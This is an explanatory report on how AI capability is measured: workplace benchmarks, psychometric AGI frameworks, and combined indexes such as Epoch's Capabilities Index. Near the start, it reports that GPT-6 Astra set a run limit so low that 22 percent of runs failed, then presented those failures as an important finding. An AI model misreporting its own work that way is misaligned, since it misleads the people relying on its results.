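Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not produce an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

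*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested those two models and four others in November on tasks from its own work. None met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. Epoch is one small research organization, so its tasks represent a narrow range of jobs. It had also dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps a test challenging, but the score then understates how much of the original work AI can do.

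The research firm SemiAnalysis chose the work for its test, GDPx, differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them. The test's 206 tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4 percent.

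The models' safety filters block some work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowers both scores. A customer may reasonably count a refusal as a failure, but doing so in a safety assessment could hide an ability the model has.

| Test | Work | How evaluators score it | Top published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks, about 7 hours | Wins and ties against an expert | GPT-5.2 Pro, 74% |
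| Epoch's staff tasks | Research and design | Average share of requirements met | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 65% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, about 2 hours | An AI judge checks a list of facts | Opus 4.6, 30% |
| GDPx | Advanced technical and professional work | Full or partial success, depending on the field | GPT-6.2 Astra, 19.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, about 29 hours | A reasonable client would accept the work | Fable 5, 15.8% |
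| AA-Briefcase | Projects lasting weeks | Every requirement met | Fable 5, 3% |

### Turning a pass rate into a wage share

None of these scores measures the share of wages paid for tasks that AI can do. To measure that, researchers would need to sample tasks from every occupation, weight each result by the pay for that kind of work, and count only tasks that AI can do well enough to replace the worker's time.

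Weighting projects by pay can make a large difference to an AI's automation rate. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, but these were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2 percent of the value.

A wage-share estimate based on GDPval depends heavily on the jobs that the test leaves out. Chopra and colleagues' figures imply a total US wage bill of roughly $10 trillion, so GDPval's 44 occupations account for about 30 percent of it. If AI could do 74 percent of the work in those occupations and nothing elsewhere, the wage share would be 0.30 × 0.74, or about 22 percent. If only 60 percent of the work in each occupation is digital, and AI can do 74 percent of that and none of the rest, the share falls to about 13 percent. But AI can surely do some work in the other occupations. If it could do a fifth of the work there, the share would rise by 14 percentage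 points.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected a larger sample of over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks from the O*NET list. They found that AI mostly improves steadily across many tasks instead of jumping ahead on a few. This makes it more reasonable to assume that results on one text task will carry over to similar ones. But the study covers only text tasks suited to language models, so it cannot fill the gap for physical or multimedia work.

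The cost of checking is another problem. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the AI once, checks the result, and does the task from scratch if the AI's version is not good enough. The expected time is:

AI time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × human time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, checking its work took an expert 109 minutes, and doing the task without AI took 404 minutes. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent. If the expert redoes the task whenever GPT-5 doesn't win, the average total is about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent of the time, the expert would have been slower than without AI.

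Even if GPT-5 won every comparison, checking its work would still take 27 percent as long as doing the task by hand. A wage share that counted the whole task as automated would leave out this checking. But the calculation somewhat understates the time AI saves, because companies often check human work too and can use some of the AI work that lost its comparisons.

Failed attempts also cost money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If every run reached that limit, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's price. Most runs cost less, so $950 is an upper bound.

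The third problem is reliability. A pass rate of 74 percent could mean that AI always succeeds on 74 percent of tasks, or that it succeeds on every task 74 percent of the time. In the first case, an employer who knows which tasks are safe can hand them over completely, but in the second, someone has to check everything. Using a wage share means assuming something close to the first case, but a single average score doesn't show which case holds. Small error rates also compound when tasks depend on each other. An AI that gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get all ten right only 35 percent of the time.

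### Revenue as a market check

AI companies' revenue is a check on these tests, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for work they cannot use. Revenue also reflects uses in occupations researchers have not sampled, and a company cannot raise it just by training a model to do well on a known test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that revenue at the leading AI companies grew historically fast in 2025. This is good evidence that AI is useful, but it does not show what share of paid work AI could do.

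Prices are the main difficulty, as they were for the profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on. An average GDPval task costs $361 in expert wages, but running GPT-5 on it cost about 76 cents. If AI did the task at that price, less than a dollar of revenue would replace $361 of wages. Revenue also leaves out much of the benefit to users. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI gives US consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they pay.

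Revenue can overstate ability too, since customers pay for failed attempts, experiments and entertainment as well as finished work. It is also a poor measure of abilities that companies withhold from general sale, such as Astra's strongest cyber capabilities.

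## Testing AI across the range of human cognitive abilities

### The case for measuring abilities

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test AI on work that people already pay for. Supporters of the psychometric view prefer to test the abilities behind the work, because the same abilities matter for tasks nobody has thought of yet. A person who reasons well, learns quickly and remembers what they learn can take up an occupation that did not exist when they left school. A high score on today's spreadsheets and price quotes is weaker evidence of that flexibility. Official lists of occupations also leave out criminal uses of AI, which draw on general abilities too.

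A cognitive profile can also help explain failures. GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, but that figure doesn't show what the model lacked. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested its abilities one by one, it scored zero for visual reasoning, a weakness they think limits AI agents in complex digital environments. If one missing ability holds back many kinds of work, fixing it could improve a model at all of them at once, with little warning for anyone who had tracked only finished projects.

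The third argument, from Aguilera Briones, is that economic value is not a cognitive property. If translators' pay fell by half, the share of wages paid for tasks AI can do would change, even though no AI system had changed.

### Ten abilities at 10 percent each

Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from CHC theory and make each worth 10 percent of a total score. They divide each ability into narrower skills and give sample questions for testing AI systems. They leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of a system's motors and sensors.

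| Ability (10 points each) | A sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the chips in a sealed can are moldy | 0 | 7 |
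| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a draft novel that the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
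| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 10 of those points were for seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do. GPT-5's scores vary within a single ability. In auditory processing, it got all 4 points for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgement. In long-term memory retrieval, it got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding made-up facts. One of the questions used to test for made-up facts is about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never took place.

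Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which means that neither could reliably keep what it learned one day for use the next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the user has to explain everything again in each new conversation.

People who use AI at work may not notice the problem, because developers have found ways around it. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strong ability to make up for a weak one. For example, a programmer can paste an entire codebase into the model's input each time, using the model's large working memory in place of long-term storage. This is expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a model that misremembers facts can look them up with a search engine, but searching doesn't help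 it learn from its own past work.

### Scores since GPT-5

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that GPT-5.4 running inside agent software would outscore GPT-5, especially on memory, but fall short of 100 percent. He also doubts that 100 percent would be enough for AGI, since some abilities are hard to test.

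Newer results are available for on-the-spot reasoning, which Hendrycks and colleagues say includes the abstract reasoning that the ARC-AGI puzzles test. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent into an interactive environment without telling it the rules or the goal. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reports that leading models scored under 1 percent when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, while people scored 100 percent. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent, though only with a special test setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). On the older ARC-AGI-2, the winning competition score rose from 24 to 91 percent in a year.

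This progress would hardly change the total. Full marks for on-the-spot reasoning would add only 3 points to GPT-5's score. Further progress in mathematics would add nothing, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points. The scale stops at the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult, so it does not measure ability beyond that. Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, 39 were for memory, perception and speed. A model could therefore become a far better scientist or hacker without much change in its score. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that several dangerous kinds of AI could arrive before AGI.

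### From ten scores to one number

One objection to the total is that equal weights are arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they chose them to favor breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. The choice greatly affects the score. GPT-5 would score 79 percent if knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning counted for 20 percent each and the other six abilities shared the remaining 20 percent. It would score 44 percent if the three memory abilities counted for 20 percent each and the other seven shared the remaining 40 percent.

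The ranking of the two models is much more reliable than the level of their scores. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. But as with the wage share, a safety threshold, such as a score of 60 percent that triggers extra precautions, depends on the level.

Averaging also lets a strong ability make up for a missing one in the overall score, whatever the weights are. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero for long-term memory storage. They warn that this total would be misleading and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it.

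Weak abilities lower some other kinds of average more than they lower the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As percentages of full marks, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their arithmetic mean is 57 percent. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the scores' product. Since one score is zero, the geometric mean is also zero, however high the other nine are.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these as two cases of one formula, in which *s* stands for each of the *n* scores:

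mean with exponent *p* = [(sum of all *s*^*p*) ÷ *n*]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, weak scores count for more. With *p* = 0.5, you average the square roots of the scores and square the result, which gives GPT-5 a score of 49 percent. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and it gives the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest single score.

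Fourati does not choose one exponent. He calculates the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which is the same as measuring the area under the curve and dividing by its width. On this coherence-based measure, GPT-4 scores 7 percent and GPT-5 scores 24 percent. (He starts from 58 percent for GPT-5, one point above the published total.)

A system with nine perfect scores and no long-term storage has an arithmetic mean of 90 percent, but its coherence score would be only about 38 percent. The coherence score can also rise sharply when the weakest ability improves. If GPT-5's score for long-term storage rose from 0 to 30 percent, its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 55 percent.

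The coherence measure also has an arbitrary element. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth of a perfect score. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15 or 16 percent. Using one thousandth would give about 31 percent. No memory test can distinguish a millionth from a thousandth, so the difference between the two results has nothing to do with the model.

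Fourati supports his measure by noting that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's 24 percent on his measure than to 58 percent. This is weak evidence, because scores on a benchmark depend on how hard its designers made it.

Whether one missing ability should lower the whole score depends on the task. A system without long-term storage would struggle to run a six-month project, but it could still finish a job that fits into one session. The arithmetic mean therefore exaggerates its ability to run long projects, and the coherence score may understate its ability to do short jobs.

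### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind has proposed two ways of comparing AI with people. Its 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* rates systems by how many tasks they can do (generality) and how well they do them (performance). Todd explains that the comparison is with people skilled at each task. A "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" AGI matches the 90th, and the highest level beats everyone. A 2025 update of the paper put existing systems at "emerging", the level below "competent".

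The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues replaces the open-ended range of tasks with ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The framework does not treat mathematics and reading as separate faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues do.

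To test a system, researchers first give it a range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate one ability, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private, and an outside party should check the tasks and results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone in it has finished upper secondary school. Finally, the researchers calculate what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. If it outscores 620 out of 1,000 adults on memory tasks, it is at the 62nd percentile for memory.

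The results form a profile of ten percentiles, which Burnell and colleagues do not add up. They regard a score below the median on any faculty as a significant weakness. A system scoring above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations.

Most adults would not score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would, though the general factor makes the true number higher. But the median adult is an easy standard for specialist skills. A system could beat most adults at drafting contracts and still be worse than most lawyers, which is why it mattered that *Levels of AGI* chose skilled people as its comparison group.

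Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. They judge a system by what it achieves, regardless of how, and would test it together with any built-in tools. An AI agent that saves notes to a file and reads them the next day could then do well on memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues might call the notes a contortion. Burnell and colleagues admit that a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet during the test.

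They expect cognitive tests to show why a system fails and how to improve it. They recommend tests of real work, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, for decisions about releasing a system and for predicting its economic effects. They see the two kinds of test as complementary.

### What the benchmark competition produced

The paper's three example profiles describe hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests did not exist. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 competition on the data science platform Kaggle to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

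Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games, was one of the winners in the executive functions track. In one group of games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes a Claude Haiku model that spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, then decided to finish the farm anyway. In the other group, the player has to discover which creatures beat which, and these relationships may reverse mid-game. All five people who tried the games found them easy.

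Many entries concerned metacognition. *Prajna-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on 100 items each, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58. The nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that GAUGE, which tests whether a model recognizes its own uncertainty, won one of the four grand prizes. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that AI had obviously written another prize-winning entry.

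Each of these tests covers a single faculty and comes from a separate team. To build the profile that Burnell and colleagues describe, researchers would still have to give a full set of such tests to the same systems and to a representative sample of adults. Five volunteers can show that a game is playable, but they are too few to place a model on the range of human performance.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

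A test that works on people may measure something else in a language model. Remembering a list of nonsense words is hard for people because they can hold only a few items in mind at once. A model has the whole list in its input and can consult it at any time. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text. GPT-5 was much better at handling long documents, but that improvement appeared only in the reading score.

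Speed is another doubtful case. A person's reaction time reflects how fast their nervous system works, but a model's depends partly on the computer it runs on and the network connection. Burnell and colleagues therefore leave speed out of their list of faculties and suggest measuring it alongside all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total score, and pointing quickly with a mouse is worth 1 point, the same as planning.

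Hendrycks and colleagues defend human tests on the grounds that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. This is a good reason to start from the list of human abilities, but it doesn't show that a particular question measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. The list comes from studies of how people differ from each other, and Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to critics who question it even as a theory of people.

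Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI and that AI systems will probably develop abilities people do not have, so they expect to revise their list of faculties. They also want several differently designed tests for each faculty, so that a system cannot do well overall with a trick that works on only one format. They include the possibility that a test does not measure the faculty it is meant to measure in the uncertainty of every score.

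Careful design can remove some of the doubt. A model asked how confident it is may only produce a plausible number, so zxsimon proposes making it bet instead. Suppose a right answer earns $1, a wrong one costs $3 and declining to answer costs nothing. A model that wants to maximize its expected winnings should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure, so its choices reveal its confidence. But betting well is only one part of metacognition. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) presents five tests of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, and states that they are not a validated scale of metacognition.

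The most useful evidence would show that the scores predict performance outside the test. Psychologists have spent decades comparing people's test results with their later success at work. zxsimon notes that little such research exists for language models, and says Turn Bench does not supply it. He also worries that a model's score depends on how well the prompt draws out its abilities, and suggests testing each model with many prompts. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They expect, for instance, that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long projects, but they have no data on this yet.

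### Leaked questions

Psychological tests depend on people not having seen the answers. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, which may include the test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes also train on material very similar to a test to raise their models' scores. They advise examiners to rephrase the questions or use similar ones. A model should still do well on these if it has learned the skill rather than memorized the answers.

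Google DeepMind used this idea in Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 simple questions that it launched in November 2026. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a test of reliability. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Typical tasks are counting blocks and reading a sign. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent. A second competition offers $50,000 in prizes to people who find more tasks that leading models get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

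Hendrycks and colleagues also defend their definition on the grounds that it is a list of tasks, not a fixed set of questions. Examiners can choose the best tests available at the time, so no company can prepare for all of them. But this makes the score harder to repeat, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that some of their tasks are more precise than others and that different people could score the same system differently. Aguilera Briones rated the psychometric definition "high" for having standard procedures that others can repeat, which seems generous for a test whose questions the examiner chooses. The private tests that Burnell and colleagues want would be easier to repeat, but outsiders would have to trust whoever holds the questions.

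## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities and made each worth 10 percent of the total. Researchers can build a capability index without such a list by gathering the scores of many models on many benchmarks, then estimating the single number per model that best accounts for all the scores.

Combining benchmarks is difficult in practice because no model has scores on all of them. Researchers rarely run old models on the hardest new benchmarks, where they would score near zero, or new models on the oldest ones, where they would get almost everything right. A plain average of the available scores would favor models tested on easy benchmarks.

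### Putting different tests on one scale

Schools have the same difficulty when students sit different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with it by estimating the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the tests on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a simple version for AI models:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

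Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, relates these to the model's expected score on the benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 percent on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have a slope of 0.21. On WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming with a slope of 0.08, the expected score rises only from 39 to 59 percent. ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to that difficulty, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capability.

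The method can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. For example, suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both have a slope of 0.1, and Easy has a difficulty of 100. Model A has scores on both, but Model B has a score only on Hard.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 25% |
| Model B | Not tested | 50% |

Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a benchmark:

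capability − difficulty = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope

For Model A on Easy, this is ln(9) ÷ 0.1, or about 22, so Model A's capability is 122. On Hard it is ln(1/3) ÷ 0.1, or about −11, so Hard's difficulty must be 133. Model B scored 50 percent on Hard, so its capability is also 133. It is 11 points ahead of Model A and should score about 96 percent on Easy, which it never took.

Model A is the only link between the two tests, so any error in its scores also affects Model B. Suppose a badly written prompt caused Model A to score 25 percent on Hard instead of 40 percent. Correcting that score would put Hard's difficulty at about 126 and lower Model B's capability by 7 points, even though nobody had retested Model B. If Model A had taken only Easy, the two models could not be compared.

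Real data contain many more links, so a single error matters less. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average.

Researchers have to choose the scale's zero point and unit because the data do not determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes.

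### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind paid for the original paper, and some of its safety researchers helped write it, but Epoch owns the index.

Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The scale has no maximum, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. A 10-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale because the formula depends only on the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. However, equal gains do not necessarily have the same economic value or add the same amount of danger.

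Time horizons offer one way to interpret differences in capability scores. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes time horizons for models. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

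| Released | Model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 162 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch dated the speedup to April 2024 and found that the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Progress roughly doubled in speed in both analyses, but an April start would predate the first reasoning models and weaken the case that they caused the speedup.

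Fable 5.2 scored higher than this trend predicted. Extending the line through the earlier record holders gives a score of about 168 for November 2026, and the model reached its score roughly five months ahead of that line. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart note that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but that this score is only one data point.

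Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected the doubling within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method gave a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

The individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, which is more than five months of progress at the current rate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, November 2026) introduced a new way of computing these intervals. A Bayesian model estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, so Epoch can now calculate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. For example, Astra has a 72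 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

Epoch also recalculates all the scores together when new results arrive, so a model's score can change without a new test of that model. Astra's score was 166 in one Epoch analysis and 169 in a later one. A developer that tied a safeguard to a fixed score would have to decide which version of the index to use.

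### Anthropic's version and Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own index with the same method. The index includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic uses it to check whether its models are improving faster than before, which could be a sign that AI is speeding up AI research.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's hacking ability. According to the system card (a report on a model's test results) for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was 1 point above the trend, which is within the margin of error.

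The size of the acceleration depends heavily on when the faster trend is assumed to begin. Anthropic's estimates for Mythos Preview show growth rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or to 1.86 times the earlier rate, if the break came at Opus 4.5. If the break came at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or to 4.28 times the earlier rate. The second estimate relies on two models released about two months apart, so a small error in either score would change it a lot.

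Opus 4.7 is not good evidence of whether the faster pace will last, because it was weaker than Mythos Preview and came out too soon afterwards to have gained much from it. Mythos Preview may have been a one-time jump. Anthropic attributed the jump to the work of its human researchers but gave no details. Outsiders could not easily check the size of the jump, because Epoch has a cybersecurity score for an early version of Mythos Preview but no general score.

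### Evidence for a general factor

The formula gives every model a single score even if the benchmarks have little in common. The score describes something general only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, as people do on psychological tests.

The first studies disagreed about how many factors underlie benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors among 29 models, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one general factor and a smaller one that combined knowledge with reading and writing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average loading on Ilić and Gignac's general factor was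 0.81. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so the general factor explained about 66 percent.

Later work mostly supports a single large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that explained 75 percent of the variance among 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported 90 percent, using a much smaller set of models and tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the largest dimension in the data behind the ECI explained only about half of the variance.

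| Study | Data | Variance explained by the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks made since 2023, models with at least 8 scores | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

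These percentages are hard to compare, partly because the studies used different methods and partly because the number of benchmarks matters. Epoch and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* both used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. If every pair of *n* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the largest component's share is:

share = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*

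With a correlation of 0.5 between benchmarks, the share is 60 percent for five benchmarks but 51 percent for 40. A study with few benchmarks therefore tends to report a larger general factor, even if its benchmarks are no more closely related.

Correlations between different kinds of benchmark are more informative. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If abilities were mostly separate, the second figure should be much lower. There are exceptions, such as the correlation of only 0.04 that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge.

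### The second dimension

After removing the general component, Epoch found a second one that was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named this component "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

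This probably reflects the companies' priorities. Anthropic has concentrated on programming and autonomous agents, and that work did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A similar difference remained in autumn 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering by 164 to 167.

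### Intelligence, achievement or computing power

Epoch describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

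If one ability drives performance on all tasks, a rising index suggests that a model is also improving at dangerous tasks nobody has tested. If developers improve each ability separately, as the contingent view holds, the index mainly reflects what they chose to work on. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view and suggests that companies' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence.

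Progress over time also inflates the correlations. Epoch AI notes that AI models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, but the link would be much weaker among ten-year-olds. A correlation of 0.7 across several years of models is therefore only weak evidence that, among this month's models, the best at programming is also the best at biology.

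Ilić and Gignac also ask whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Achievement means knowledge and skill acquired through training, while intelligence includes solving problems unlike any in the training. A student who has practiced every past exam may do well in all subjects without being unusually good at new problems. To separate the two in AI, researchers would need to test a model on problems it has never practiced, but outsiders do not know what was in its training data.

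The factor may also partly reflect model size. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored higher on it, with diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues modeled capability as a straight-line function of the logarithm of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Their central estimate is that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units on their original scale, or roughly 9 ECI points.

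But training compute explains only part of the growth in capability. The same study estimated that better algorithms and data would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5) even if training compute stayed constant. That is more than half of the total growth of 0.55 units a year. The index is therefore related to training compute, but compute cannot replace it, especially since reasoning models gained so much from new training methods.

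### What the index leaves out

No statistical method can recover an ability that the benchmarks do not test. GPT-5's complete lack of long-term memory storage, for example, would not lower its ECI score unless some of the benchmarks required a model to remember earlier sessions. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results of factor studies partly to test sets that cover too few kinds of ability, and notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set for people.

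The general index's most important gap for safety is cybersecurity. It contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 to create a separate cyber index (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, but it scales all of them to rise at the same pace as the general one. Readers can therefore use them to see whether a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general score, but they can't tell whether mathematics has been improving faster than other abilities.

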